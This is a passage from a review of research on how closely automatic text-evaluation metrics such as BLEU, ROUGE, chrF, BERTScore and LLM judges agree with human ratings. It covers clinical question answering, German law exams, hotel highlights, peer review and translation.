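| | BLEU | 14.1% | 12.7% |

(BERTScore's bias on summaries exceeds its total error because random variation occasionally corrects a biased comparison.)

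Nearly all of the metrics' error is bias, so on the summaries, ROUGE-4's Kendall tau with the experts' ranking could not exceed about 0.41, however many summaries were scored. Human ratings are right on average but noisy, so in translation a metric could beat a small panel of raters, especially if the two systems being compared were close in quality.

That advantage doesn't seem to extend to summaries. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* looks only at pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores differ by the small amounts that researchers usually report as progress. For those pairs, the best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments is close to 0.

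A learned metric can be biased towards particular systems too, even if it correlates well with ratings of single outputs. von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, propose a way to measure this. They pool the outputs of all systems and fit a curve that converts a metric score into the human rating it usually goes with. For each system k they then calculate

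$$\mathrm{ED}(k) = \text{average rating predicted from the metric} - \text{average actual rating}$$

A positive value means the metric overrates the system. The gap between the highest and lowest values shows how much the metric's bias varies across systems.

They applied this to xCOMET and 15 Chinese-to-English systems from WMT's 2023 competition. Experts had marked the errors in each translation, and the highest possible rating was 0. Translations with an xCOMET score of 0.7 had an average expert rating of −5.2 if they came from the system the experts ranked first, but −10.2 if they came from the one ranked last. Overall, xCOMET underrated the best system by 0.8 points and overrated the worst by 2.0. That 2.8-point gap is large compared with the 4.5-point range of the systems' average ratings.

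The bias moved the worst system up from 15th to 12th, but 95 of the 105 pairs of systems were still in the experts' order (a tau of 0.81). A bias of this size does the most harm when systems rank close together, as they usually do when a developer is choosing between them.

### Patients' questions about a hospital stay

The largest recent test of system rankings is in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026). It used 100 cases, each with a question from a patient or relative and an excerpt from the hospital record. In one case, someone asks whether their 88-year-old mother, admitted with a head injury, had really needed antibiotics. According to the record, she had developed pneumonia.

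In a 2025 competition, 28 systems built on language models answered every question in fewer than 75 words and cited sentences from the record. Clinicians wrote a reference answer of about 75 words for each case. Three medical students, who were trainees rather than established experts, judged each of the 2,800 answers on three qualities.

| Quality | Points | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | yes 2, partially 1, no 0 | 45.5%, 31.4%, 23.1% |
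| Uses evidence from the record | yes 1, no 0, contradicts it −1 | 82.6%, 10.0%, 7.3% |
| Uses general medical knowledge | yes 1, no 0, conflicting or incorrect −1 | 27.3%, 68.9%, 3.8% |

Soni and Demner-Fushman turned these judgments into rankings in two ways. One, which they call Pyramid, adds up the points. The other, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the most likely true label. They then computed Kendall's tau between each human ranking and each metric's ranking.

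They also used two kinds of reference. One was the clinician's answer. The other, for situations where nobody has written an answer, combined the patient's question with the sentences of the record that annotators had labelled essential. The table gives the range of tau over the two human rankings. SARI is a text-simplification metric that credits correct additions, deletions and retained words.

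| Metric | Reference | Answers the question | Uses evidence | Uses knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 | – | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | clinician's answer | 0.41 to 0.44 | – | – |
| AlignScore | clinician's answer | 0.34 to 0.39 | – | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| BLEU | record | −0.39 to −0.38 | 0.31 to 0.44 | – |
| ROUGE-L | record | – | 0.26 to 0.38 | – |
| SARI | record | −0.43 to −0.40 | 0.55 to 0.66 | −0.45 to −0.18 |
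| Citation F1 | sentences labelled essential or relevant | – | 0.33 to 0.39 | – |

### What the choice of reference does

When BLEU used the record as its reference, its ranking of the systems on answering the question had a tau of −0.39, which means that about 70 percent of pairs were in the wrong order. BERTScore also had a negative tau with the record as its reference. With the clinicians' answers as its reference, BERTScore had a positive tau, slightly further from zero than BLEU's.

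The reason is probably that systems copy from the record. Soni and Demner-Fushman found that systems got low marks for answering mainly because they rephrased the record without addressing the patient's question. Close rephrasing increases overlap with the record and also earns the point for using evidence, which requires only one supported statement. This would explain why higher BLEU scores go with higher marks for using evidence but lower marks for answering.

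The table gives an extreme example, comparing the system labelled M23 with M11, which had the highest BERTScore against the clinicians' answers. The scores are percentages and come from Soni and Demner-Fushman's preprint (2025), which lists them for every system.

| Metric | M23, clinicians' answers | M23, record | M11, clinicians' answers | M11, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.6 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
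| ROUGE | 12.7 | 52.4 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| BERTScore | 19.1 | 57.8 | 42.5 | 29.0 |
| AlignScore | 9.2 | 91.2 | 35.8 | 52.2 |

M23 presumably quoted the record at length. It ranked last of the 28 systems on all six similarity and entailment metrics when clinicians' answers were the reference. When the record was the reference, it ranked first on five of them and last on SARI. The competition's overall score, which also includes citation accuracy, would rank M23 23rd using the clinicians' answers and first using the record.

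M23 is an extreme case, but the two references disagree about the other systems as well. In the preprint's figures, the BERTScore ranking based on clinicians' answers is unrelated to the one based on the record (tau = −0.01), even though the formula and the outputs are the same.

Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude that reference answers are worth the effort. Clinicians had to write 100 short answers, whereas the students made 25,200 judgments, and the answers can be reused to evaluate new systems. This is a good argument for using them to judge whether a system answers the patient's question. But clinicians' answers may not be the best reference for every quality, since overlap with the record predicted the use of evidence better than citation accuracy did.

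The results also offer little evidence about hallucination. The knowledge criterion penalises false statements, but the students found conflicting or incorrect knowledge in only 3.8 percent of judgments, so the ranking mostly reflects how often a system added any general knowledge. BERTScore's tau of about 0.5 on this criterion therefore mainly shows that systems whose answers resembled the clinicians' also tended to add more general knowledge.

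### Is a tau of 0.56 a close match?

Soni and Demner-Fushman write in their abstract that automated rankings "closely matched human ratings". The 28 systems form 378 pairs. At a tau of 0.56, BERTScore's ranking matches the students' on about 295 pairs and differs on 83, or 22 percent. ROUGE-1's ranking differs on 28 percent. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval for BERTScore's tau is 0.35 to 0.71. The 0.56 is probably a little too high, since BERTScore was the best of many metrics.

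Disagreement among the students may not excuse this. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.35 for answering the question, 0.22 for using evidence and 0.16 for using knowledge. The last two values are low partly because one label dominated, which made chance agreement likely. Pairs of students agreed about the use of evidence on 76.5 percent of answers, but raters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 70 percent.

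Low agreement on single answers affects a ranking less, though, because the raters' random errors average out, just as a metric's do. Each system's total is based on 300 judgments per quality. When Soni and Demner-Fushman used only one student's judgment per answer, the ranking on answering the question still had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking from all three judgments, meaning about 2 percent of pairs were out of order. That tau is somewhat inflated because the single judgment is also one of the three, but a third of the human labels still reproduced the full ranking far better than BERTScore did.

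The ranking on general knowledge is less reliable because the two ways of combining the judgments had a tau as low as 0.69 with each other, so no metric could match both closely. Averaging also can't remove a misjudgment that the students shared, such as mistaking a confident answer for a complete one.

"Closely matched" is therefore too strong. BERTScore could separate the better systems from the poor ones, as the paper's title says, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to choose among the best three. Soni and Demner-Fushman are more cautious in their advice than in their abstract, recommending metrics for screening systems and catching regressions, and expert review for ambiguous or high-risk answers.

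### Six years of biomedical questions

A much older study found a closer match, but with a different metric, ROUGE. *Classification Betters Regression in Query-based Multi-document Summarisation Techniques for Question Answering* (Mollá and Jones, 2019) used data from BioASQ, an annual competition in which systems answer biomedical questions and experts grade the free-text answers. It compared each entry's average expert grade with its ROUGE scores, over 28 batches of questions from the competition's first six years.

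| ROUGE-2 | Tau, all entries pooled | Tau, within batches |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Recall | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The within-batch figures are the fairer test because they count only pairs of entries that answered the same questions. Ranking by precision matched the experts' order for about 86 percent of those pairs, while ranking by recall did no better than chance.

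Mollá and Jones submitted five entries to BioASQ in 2018, and recall on a ROUGE variant that also counts separated word pairs sometimes ranked them differently from the experts. The entry with the highest recall in every batch got the lowest expert grade of the five in two batches. Another had the lowest recall in every batch but got the highest expert grade, or tied for it, in two. An entry can raise its recall by including more sentences, but BioASQ's experts also grade precision and repetition. Averaging over more questions would not have fixed this error, because it is systematic, like the one caused by Y's style in the example.

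The good result for precision may not hold for today's systems. Many of the early entries copied whole sentences from research abstracts, and the experts who wrote the references tended to copy from the same passages, so shared wording was a fair sign that a system had picked the right sentences. Mollá and Jones also warn that precision could favour very short answers if developers trained a system to maximise it.

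### Systems that differ a lot

High correlations in recent studies often come from comparing systems of very different quality. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) tests six systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Two experts accepted or rejected each translation in 178 tasks. BLEU's ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.72 for an LLM judge.

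But the share of output that compiled gave a rho of 0.99, although a statement can compile and mean the wrong thing. That share ranged from 4.5 percent for one system to 55.6 percent for another. With gaps this large, almost any measure that falls when a system fails will rank the systems well, and the paper calls the ranking a coarse test.

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) compares both levels on the same answers. Its questions cover facts well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not abroad. Native speakers, who were not subject experts, judged whether each answer was correct. The first column averages the rank correlations for each country and language. The second uses a form of Pearson r for yes-or-no judgments, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

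| Metric, text questions | Systems, rho | Single answers, r |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.73 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | – |
| BLEURT | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These are good results for simple metrics, and chrF did better than BERTScore. But the conditions were favourable, because most reference answers were short names and only a handful of systems were tested, with large differences between them. On the Czech questions, the strongest open model got 60 percent right and the weakest 23 percent, according to the LLM judge. When the questions were about photographs, chrF's rho for systems fell to 0.55, and BERTScore's was negative in some settings.

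The metrics did less well in comparisons of leading models. In EuroExec, Arnal and colleagues found that neither BLEU nor ROUGE-Lsum ranked the systems in the same order as the experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares three systems for each of the two West African languages. For one language, BLEU and chrF++ ranked the same system first as people did but swapped the other two. For the other, both metrics ranked Claude first, while people preferred GPT-4o. A random ranking of three systems would put the right one first a third of the time. *BenGER* (2026), on German law, adds little here because it checks system rankings against an LLM judge, not people.

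Competition organisers have drawn different conclusions from this kind of evidence. BioASQ still uses experts' manual scores as its official measure for free-text answers (Nentidis et al., 2026, *Overview of BioASQ 2026*). The successor to the hospital-question competition ranks written answers by an unweighted average of six metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-Lsum, BERTScore and AlignScore (*HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026).

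In an unweighted average, metrics with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. Among the 2025 entrants, excluding M23, AlignScore against the clinicians' answers ranged from 22.7 to 47.9, BERTScore from 29.3 to 42.5 and BLEU from 2.5 to 8.4. If the 2026 scores have a similar spread, AlignScore will affect the ranking about twice as much as BERTScore, although BERTScore was closer to the students' judgments of which systems answered the question.

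## Why are the correlations usually weak and sometimes strong?

A similarity metric predicts expert ratings well only if its score rises as the output gets closer in meaning to the reference, and if the outputs closest in meaning are the ones experts rate highly.

These two relations multiply. Let m be the metric's score, s the output's closeness in meaning to the reference, and q the expert's rating. If the metric has no connection with the rating except through meaning, the partial correlation between m and q given s is zero, and the formula for partial correlation reduces to

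$$r_{mq} = r_{ms} \times r_{sq}$$

Two fairly good correlations of 0.6 therefore multiply to give a weak one of 0.36, which is about the correlation between ROUGE-Lsum and the executives' grades in EuroExec. The actual correlation can be higher than this product, because a metric can also be related to ratings in other ways. For example, if longer answers are better and also score higher, the metric will correlate with quality even if it measures meaning badly.

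### Does the score follow meaning?

Most studies compare scores directly with ratings of quality, so they can't show which of the two relations failed. In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) tested the relation between score and meaning separately. They collected instructors' comments on college students' essays and wanted to know how often language models made the same points. Because one comment can contain several points ("This is well-written, but try to make it more concise" has two), they first split the comments into single points.

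Two graduate students then scored 120 pairs of points for similarity, from 0 (unrelated or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent as feedback). They considered what each point was about and what it recommended or criticised, but not whether the advice was good.

| Method | Pearson r with the students' similarity scores |
|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | below 0.1 |
| BERTScore, MiniLM and MPNet embeddings | below 0.3 |
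| OpenAI's large embedding model, with a describing phrase | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano as a judge | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 as a judge | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a judge | 0.81 |

Disagreement between the two students doesn't explain the low correlations. Their scores correlated at 0.76, so a method's correlation with them could still reach about 0.93. If BLEU measures similarity in meaning this poorly, it could hardly predict quality even where the best feedback always made the same points as the instructor.

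The large embedding model's result depended heavily on added context, reaching 0.67 when the team put the phrase "Semantic content of instructor feedback on a student-written paragraph" before each text. The phrase may have made the model represent the advice more and the essay's subject less. If the team chose the phrase using the same 120 pairs, 0.67 is probably somewhat too high.

Word matching is hard to apply to feedback because the model's comment and the instructor's are about the same paragraph, so they can share words even when they disagree. Suppose an instructor writes "Add more sensory detail here". A model that writes "Great sensory detail here" is saying nearly the opposite, but its comment gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67. "What did the kitchen smell like?" is a good way to ask for the same revision, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the instructor's comment.

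### Small errors and large differences in wording

BLEU, ROUGE and chrF do not give more weight to the words that matter most. If an answer copies a 200-word reference exactly but changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 199/200, or 0.995. Replacing one "but" with "however" instead would give the same score, and replacing 60 words with synonyms would lower it to 0.70.

Now suppose that differences in wording give answers' ROUGE scores a standard deviation of 0.08, and that the wrong dose lowers a score by 0.005. The probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one is

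$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.005}{0.08\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.52$$

which is barely better than a coin toss. In an eight-word answer, one wrong word costs 0.125, and with the same spread in wording the probability would be 0.87. So an overlap metric can notice an error if the answer is short or if correct answers are all worded in much the same way. Differences in length add further variation unrelated to accuracy, as they did when ROUGE labelled long correct answers as hallucinations.

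### Word forms and tokenizers

How a program divides text into words also affects which words it can match. Hebrew poses the same problem as Arabic, because it attaches "the" and "and" to the following word.

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, tested this on news summaries by GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro in eight languages. Crowd workers and students rated the summaries' coherence and completeness. The team had damaged a third of the summaries because ratings in an earlier trial had varied too little.

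For Arabic and Hebrew together, ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.23 with coherence. Switching to the tokenizer from multilingual BERT, which breaks words into smaller pieces, raised it to 0.08. Reducing all words to their dictionary forms raised BLEU's correlation with completeness from −0.10 to 0.40. But in Chinese and Yoruba, whose words change form very little, the new tokenizer lowered ROUGE-L's correlation with coherence from 0.19 to 0.14.

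The gains for Arabic and Hebrew may be partly an artefact of pooling the two languages, which Mondshine and colleagues appear to have done. The average coherence rating was 2.6 in Arabic and 3.8 in Hebrew, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.1, so language alone accounts for about 28 percent of the variance in the pooled ratings. A metric that gave all the texts in one language higher scores could therefore have a correlation with the ratings as high as 0.53 or as low as −0.53, without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones in either language.

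This could explain why chrF had a correlation of −0.46 with coherence, even though a character-based metric should suit these languages better than a word-based one. The Hebrew raters may have used a different scale from the four-point one that the paper describes, because ratings on a four-point scale can't have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1.1.

Another result suggests that something besides word matching changed. The team damaged coherence partly by replacing nouns and verbs with their dictionary forms. Converting every text to dictionary forms hides that damage from BLEU, so BLEU's correlation with coherence should have fallen, but it rose from −0.30 to 0.30.

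### Cosines in a narrow range

Embeddings can match "tablet" with "pill", but some networks produce embeddings that all point in nearly the same direction. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) studied 19 networks on seven sets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. In nine of the networks, a few directions accounted for a large share of the variance. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 41 percent of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

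A narrow range of scores doesn't weaken a correlation by itself, since stretching all the scores equally leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation weakens because of what the remaining differences between scores reflect. Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first is large and unrelated to meaning, and the other two represent meaning.

| Pair | Embeddings | Cosine, all three numbers | Cosine, last two numbers |
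|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meanings | (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.992 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated meanings | (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) | 0.998 | 0 |

The unrelated pair has the higher cosine because its first coordinate is larger. Rescaling can't repair this, because the order is already wrong.

Cosine similarity had an average Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the human labels in the nine crowded networks, compared with 0.60 in the other ten. Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance from each network. This raised the average for the crowded networks to 0.42 but slightly lowered it for the others, whose highest-variance directions held useful information about meaning.

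Crowding mainly affects language models that haven't been trained to compare sentences. Most of the models trained for that purpose, including versions of MiniLM and MPNet, had well-spread embeddings. If Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues used similar versions, crowding doesn't explain why the correlations in their test were below 0.3. A likelier reason is that comments on the same paragraph share a subject, so their embeddings are close whatever the comments recommend.

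### Good texts that differ from the reference

Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would predict ratings poorly if a good answer could differ in meaning from the reference. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues used an LLM to match the points in models' feedback to those in instructors' comments, and none of 74 combinations of model and prompt exceeded an F1 of 0.4. The models may have given poor feedback, or they may have raised worthwhile points that the instructors didn't mention. The study doesn't show which, because nobody rated how helpful the models' comments were.

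It did include a test in which a writing expert ranked three model-written comments on each of 20 paragraphs. The F1 scores correlated with the expert's rankings at 0.84. But the expert ranked the comments by comparing them with the instructor's feedback, and the team had picked comments with F1 scores of about 0, 0.5 and 1. The test therefore shows that the method can recognise large differences in closeness to the instructor's feedback, but not that it can measure quality.

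Scientific peer review gives a better idea of how much good texts can differ. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, collected reviews of about 300 papers submitted to three machine learning conferences. When they scored human reviews against other human reviews of the same paper, the average BERTScore was only about 12 to 18, on a scale from −100 to 100. These scores are probably rescaled so that 0 is the typical score for two unrelated sentences. If so, two reviews of the same paper score only a little higher on average than unrelated sentences do.

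Teo and colleagues also compared four automated reviewers. AgentReview, which simulates discussions between reviewers, authors and conference chairs, wrote the reviews most similar to human reviews. The team's own system, MLR, scored fairly low on most of the similarity metrics. To test how well each system judged the papers, they had GPT-4.1 predict each paper's score from the system's review, then correlated these predictions with the human reviewers' scores.

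| System | NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2025 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentReview (most similar to human reviews) | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| MLR (low on most similarity metrics) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

MLR also noticed more than 70 percent of the most serious contradictions that the team had planted in papers, about four times as many as the next-best system, though part of this lead came from using a different language model. A developer who chose the system with the most human-like reviews would still have chosen one that was much worse at judging papers.

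ROUGE-1 was the only one of MLR's similarity scores that was high. Teo and colleagues suggest that MLR's reviews shared technical vocabulary with the human reviews but discussed different strengths and weaknesses. A metric can therefore be wrong in two ways, because texts that differ in content can score as similar and a more similar text isn't necessarily better. These two errors may partly cancel out.

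### One reference among many

When several good texts are possible, the score depends on which one is used as the reference. *Multi-Narrative Semantic Overlap Task* (2022) measured this for summaries of what several narratives have in common. Each output had four references, three by annotators and one from the news site AllSides. When the same outputs were scored against two different references, the two sets of ROUGE scores correlated at only 0.33 to 0.38 on average, even though the paper used the highest correlation from three models for each pair of references.

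This limits the correlation with expert ratings, as disagreement between raters does. If the references are equally good and interchangeable, the reliability of a score from one reference equals the correlation between scores from two references. If that correlation is, say, 0.36, a score from one reference can correlate at most at $\sqrt{0.36}$, or 0.60, with a rating that doesn't depend on the choice of reference. Averaging the scores from three references would raise the reliability to 0.63 and the limit to 0.79.

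This calculation assumes that each reference differs from the ideal randomly and independently of the others. Real references can conflict on substance, which may be why, in MORQA, adding references helped LLM judges with wound care but not with dermatology.

The limit also doesn't apply if the raters use the same reference as the metric. If that reference contains an unusual point, an output that repeats it scores higher on the metric and may also get a higher grade from the rater. Studies that give raters the reference should therefore tend to find stronger correlations, and the German law exams fit this expectation.

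### German law exams

*BenGER* reports some of the highest correlations between word overlap and human grades of long texts. It uses law exam cases, in which the candidate reads about a dispute and writes a full solution. Candidates learn to name each legal rule, define its conditions, apply them to the facts and state the result.

Three people graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. Each of the 15 cases had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person working with AI, and one by a language model. An LLM judge graded these and many other solutions. The table gives Pearson correlations, and its last three columns cover only texts by language models.

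| Metric | Human grades, 45 exam solutions | LLM judge, 180 exam solutions | LLM judge, about 6,960 solutions to published exams | LLM judge, about 6,370 short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| chrF | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 (15 solutions) | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| MoverScore | 0.85 (22 solutions) | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
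| Sentence-embedding cosine | 0.32 (22 solutions) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

BLEU's correlation of 0.70 has a 95 percent interval of 0.51 to 0.82, so even the lower end is higher than the correlations for answers about diseases, contracts or business decisions. The true interval is somewhat wider, because the 45 solutions come from only 15 cases. A metric's correlation could also be higher partly because its scores tracked how hard each case was.

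*BenGER* attributes the high correlations to the fixed format of exam solutions, in which good answers share a structure and cite many of the same statutes. Shared structure can't be enough by itself, because if every solution used the same headings and stock phrases, all the overlap scores would rise about equally and their order would not change. For the correlations to be high, the words that differ between solutions must also be the ones that affect the grade.

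Citations meet this condition well. A candidate who relies on Germany's main rule on liability for damage has to write "§ 823 Abs. 1 BGB", because there is no good paraphrase. A solution based on the wrong rule has the wrong citations and usually the wrong definitions after them, so it loses both marks and overlap. Well-structured solutions that argued from the wrong rules were one of the two most common failures among the language models, especially the open-weight ones.

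The graders' marking scheme was based on the reference solution, which probably raised the correlations too, because both the graders and the metrics were measuring closeness to the same text. *BenGER* also reports that the LLM judge gave solutions with high overlap lower marks than the human graders did. The difference between the judge's grade and the human grade correlated at −0.54 with BLEU. This is good evidence that the judge isn't biased towards text that resembles the reference, but the human graders may have been.

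Length is another part of the explanation. Controlling for it weakened the correlations with the human grades but did not remove them. Its influence is clearest in the published exams, where BLEU ranked the 12 language models almost exactly by the average length of their solutions. Of the 66 pairs of models, one was in the opposite order and one was tied. This is probably because BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the scores of solutions shorter than the reference, and the reference solutions are presumably long. Length alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the judge's ranking of the models, so BLEU could have ranked them fairly well without matching any legal content.

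The short answers provide a rough test of the explanation based on format. They also cover German law, but they lack the full exam structure, consisting of a yes or no and a brief justification, usually 50 to 170 words in all. Their highest correlation was 0.33. This drop is consistent with the explanation but could have other causes, since the short answers had a different marking scheme and a one-word change from "yes" to "no" can ruin an answer.

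Sentence-embedding similarity predicted grades poorly throughout. Its correlation with the human grades was 0.32, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.65. That is too wide to conclude much from, but the results on the larger sets of solutions were also poor. In the published exams, the 12 models' average cosине similarities all lay between 0.71 and 0.78. Llama 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.749 and 0.747, although the judge gave them 36 and 52 points out of 100.

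All exam solutions to a case discuss the same people, facts and area of law, so a single embedding of the whole text may capture little of what distinguishes them. The embedding model may also have processed only the beginning of each solution. MoverScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, did as well as the word-overlap metrics on these solutions, so embeddings as such don't seem to be the problem.

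### Hotel highlights

Simple word overlap also did well in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025). The travel company trivago uses language models to write highlights, short statements about what makes a hotel attractive. *Real-World Summarization* compared each highlight with the hotel's description. The description is a source rather than a reference answer, so the result concerns faithfulness, and we can't tell from it whether closeness to a reference predicts quality.

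For each of 120 highlights, 19 to 22 evaluators who had passed an attention check judged whether it contained a hallucination, and the team calculated the share who saw one. The paper doesn't mention any special expertise among the evaluators. The table gives Spearman correlations with the sign reversed, so a positive number means that fewer evaluators tended to report hallucinations in highlights with higher scores.

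| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.58 |
| Adjective overlap | 0.55 |
| BLEU without the brevity penalty | 0.51 |
| Noun overlap | 0.41 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.39 |
| Cosine similarity of LaBSE sentence embeddings | 0.12 |

The evaluators here judged whether the description supported the highlight, so quality was almost the same thing as closeness to the source. Word overlap was also a fairly good measure of closeness in meaning, because a highlight is about a sentence long and a model that keeps to the facts tends to reuse the description's words. Invented information usually brings in new words, as when a highlight for a hotel in Dubai mentioned views of the Hudson River.

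The direction of the comparison mattered too. Adding recall to precision, as BERTScore F1 does, lowered the correlation from 0.58 to 0.39. Recall is irrelevant here because it falls when a highlight leaves out most of the description, which every highlight is supposed to do.

The sentence embeddings failed because, as Schmidtová and colleagues explain, a highlight and a description are both about a hotel, so their cosine similarity stays high even if the highlight includes a small piece of unsupported information. Testing for support instead of similarity did not guarantee success, since an older entailment model also did badly, with a correlation of 0.08.

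The correlations were much weaker on a second set of 496 highlights, because the ratings were too noisy for any metric to predict well. Two crowd workers marked the errors in each highlight, and the number of workers who found an error had a correlation of 0.17 with word overlap, 0.22 with the entailment model's score and 0.06 with BERTScore F1. Only 24 percent of the workers passed the attention checks, and when trivago's own experts examined 60 of the marked errors, they found that 32 weren't errors.

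The small correlations that remained varied by type of error, which fits the explanation. Word overlap correlated at 0.16 with information missing from the description, 0.09 with misleading information and 0.05 with incorrect information. A misleading highlight can be made entirely of the description's words. For example, if a hotel has a pool table, a highlight that suggests a swimming pool still overlaps with the description on the word "pool".

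### When should word overlap work?

Word overlap should predict ratings when good outputs must use similar wording and serious errors change that wording. It should work well for names, dates, statutes and drug ingredients, because the correct term is often the only acceptable one. This fits chrF's fairly good results on questions about local facts in CUS-QA. Overlap should work poorly for advice, because there are many good ways to give it, and a "not" or a wrong number can reverse its meaning while barely changing the overlap.

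The comparison text must also contain what the raters are looking for. The hotel description did, because the raters were checking for claims it didn't support. An exam's reference solution does if the graders mark against it. A single peer review doesn't, because another reviewer can find different, equally real flaws. Even EuroExec's excellent references didn't, because a different plan could still be good.

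Precision should be better for predicting ratings of hallucination, and recall for predicting ratings of completeness. A score that combines them can hide the more useful one. Both work best when the outputs are of similar length or when length is part of answer quality. A metric can predict ratings only if the outputs differ enough in quality and the raters agree enough with one another.

These conditions depend on the model as well as the task. Word overlap predicted the ratings of the hotel highlights partly because the language models kept close to the description's wording. If trivago switched to a model that paraphrased more freely, overlap would fall even if the new highlights contained no more false claims, so the old correlation would not be reliable for the new model.

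A developer can test part of this with only two experts and about 30 questions. Both experts answer every question independently, and the metric scores one expert's answers against the other's. If those good answers score no higher than a model's mediocre ones, the metric is measuring something other than quality. ROUGE-L failed this test on Yim and colleagues' wound-care answers.

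## Which kind of metric has done best?

LLM judges have agreed with human raters better than any other kind of metric in most direct comparisons. The table covers 20 of the studies described so far that compared at least two families of metric with human judgments, all published from 2024 to 2026. Methods in which a language model compares texts claim by claim count as LLM judges. The last column is for studies with no overall winner, such as those where different families did best on different datasets.

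| Family | Led overall | Led on some results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 10: *Hy-MT3*, Zhao and colleagues, Enguehard and colleagues, *The Illusion of Progress*, Valjakka and colleagues, Kulkarni and colleagues, Ru and colleagues, Afzal and colleagues, Libovický and colleagues, *BenGER* | 3: Lavie and colleagues, Yim and colleagues, Santilli and colleagues |
| Token embeddings | 1: Nainia and colleagues | 5: Zainaldin and colleagues, Yim and colleagues, Croxford and colleagues, Soni and Demner-Fushman, *Report-based Recommendations* |
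| Word overlap | 1: *SHADOWBENCH* | 3: Croxford and colleagues, Soni and Demner-Fushman, *Report-based Recommendations* |
| Entailment models | 1: Schmidtová and colleagues | 1: Santilli and colleagues |
| Learned metrics | 0 | 2: Zainaldin and colleagues, Yim and colleagues |
| Character overlap | 0 | 1: Lavie and colleagues |
| Sentence embeddings | 0 | 0 |

Some of the leads are small. In *BenGER*, the judge's correlation with the human grades was 0.76 and METEOR's was 0.72, but 45 exam solutions are too few to distinguish the two. chrF's count is low partly because researchers seldom test it.

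The coefficients can be compared safely only within a study, where all the metrics scored the same outputs. For example, GPT-4's 0.76 as a judge of answers about rare diseases is a rank correlation, while BERTScore's 0.75 on translations of Galen is not. BERTScore's rank correlation on Galen was only 0.43.

### chrF and word endings

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested chrF on more kinds of text than any other study described here. They used existing datasets to measure how closely seven metrics, each in four settings, followed human ratings of single outputs. In the table, the questions about local facts come from CUS-QA, the English reading-comprehension answers from MOCHA, and the English news summaries from RoSE. The figures are Spearman correlations for each overlap metric's best setting.

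| Dataset | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Czech | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Questions, Slovak | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Questions, Ukrainian | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MOCHA | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| RoSE | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
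| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

On the Czech and Slovak questions, chrF beat every other metric, including BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT.

ROUGE did very poorly on Ukrainian because its default tokenizer discards most Cyrillic letters, which removes nearly all of an answer's words before the comparison starts. On the English version of the same questions, ROUGE reached 0.48. A tokenizer that kept Cyrillic would presumably fix the problem, so METEOR and BLEU, which also match words, are fairer comparisons. chrF still beat METEOR by 0.09 and BLEU by 0.19.

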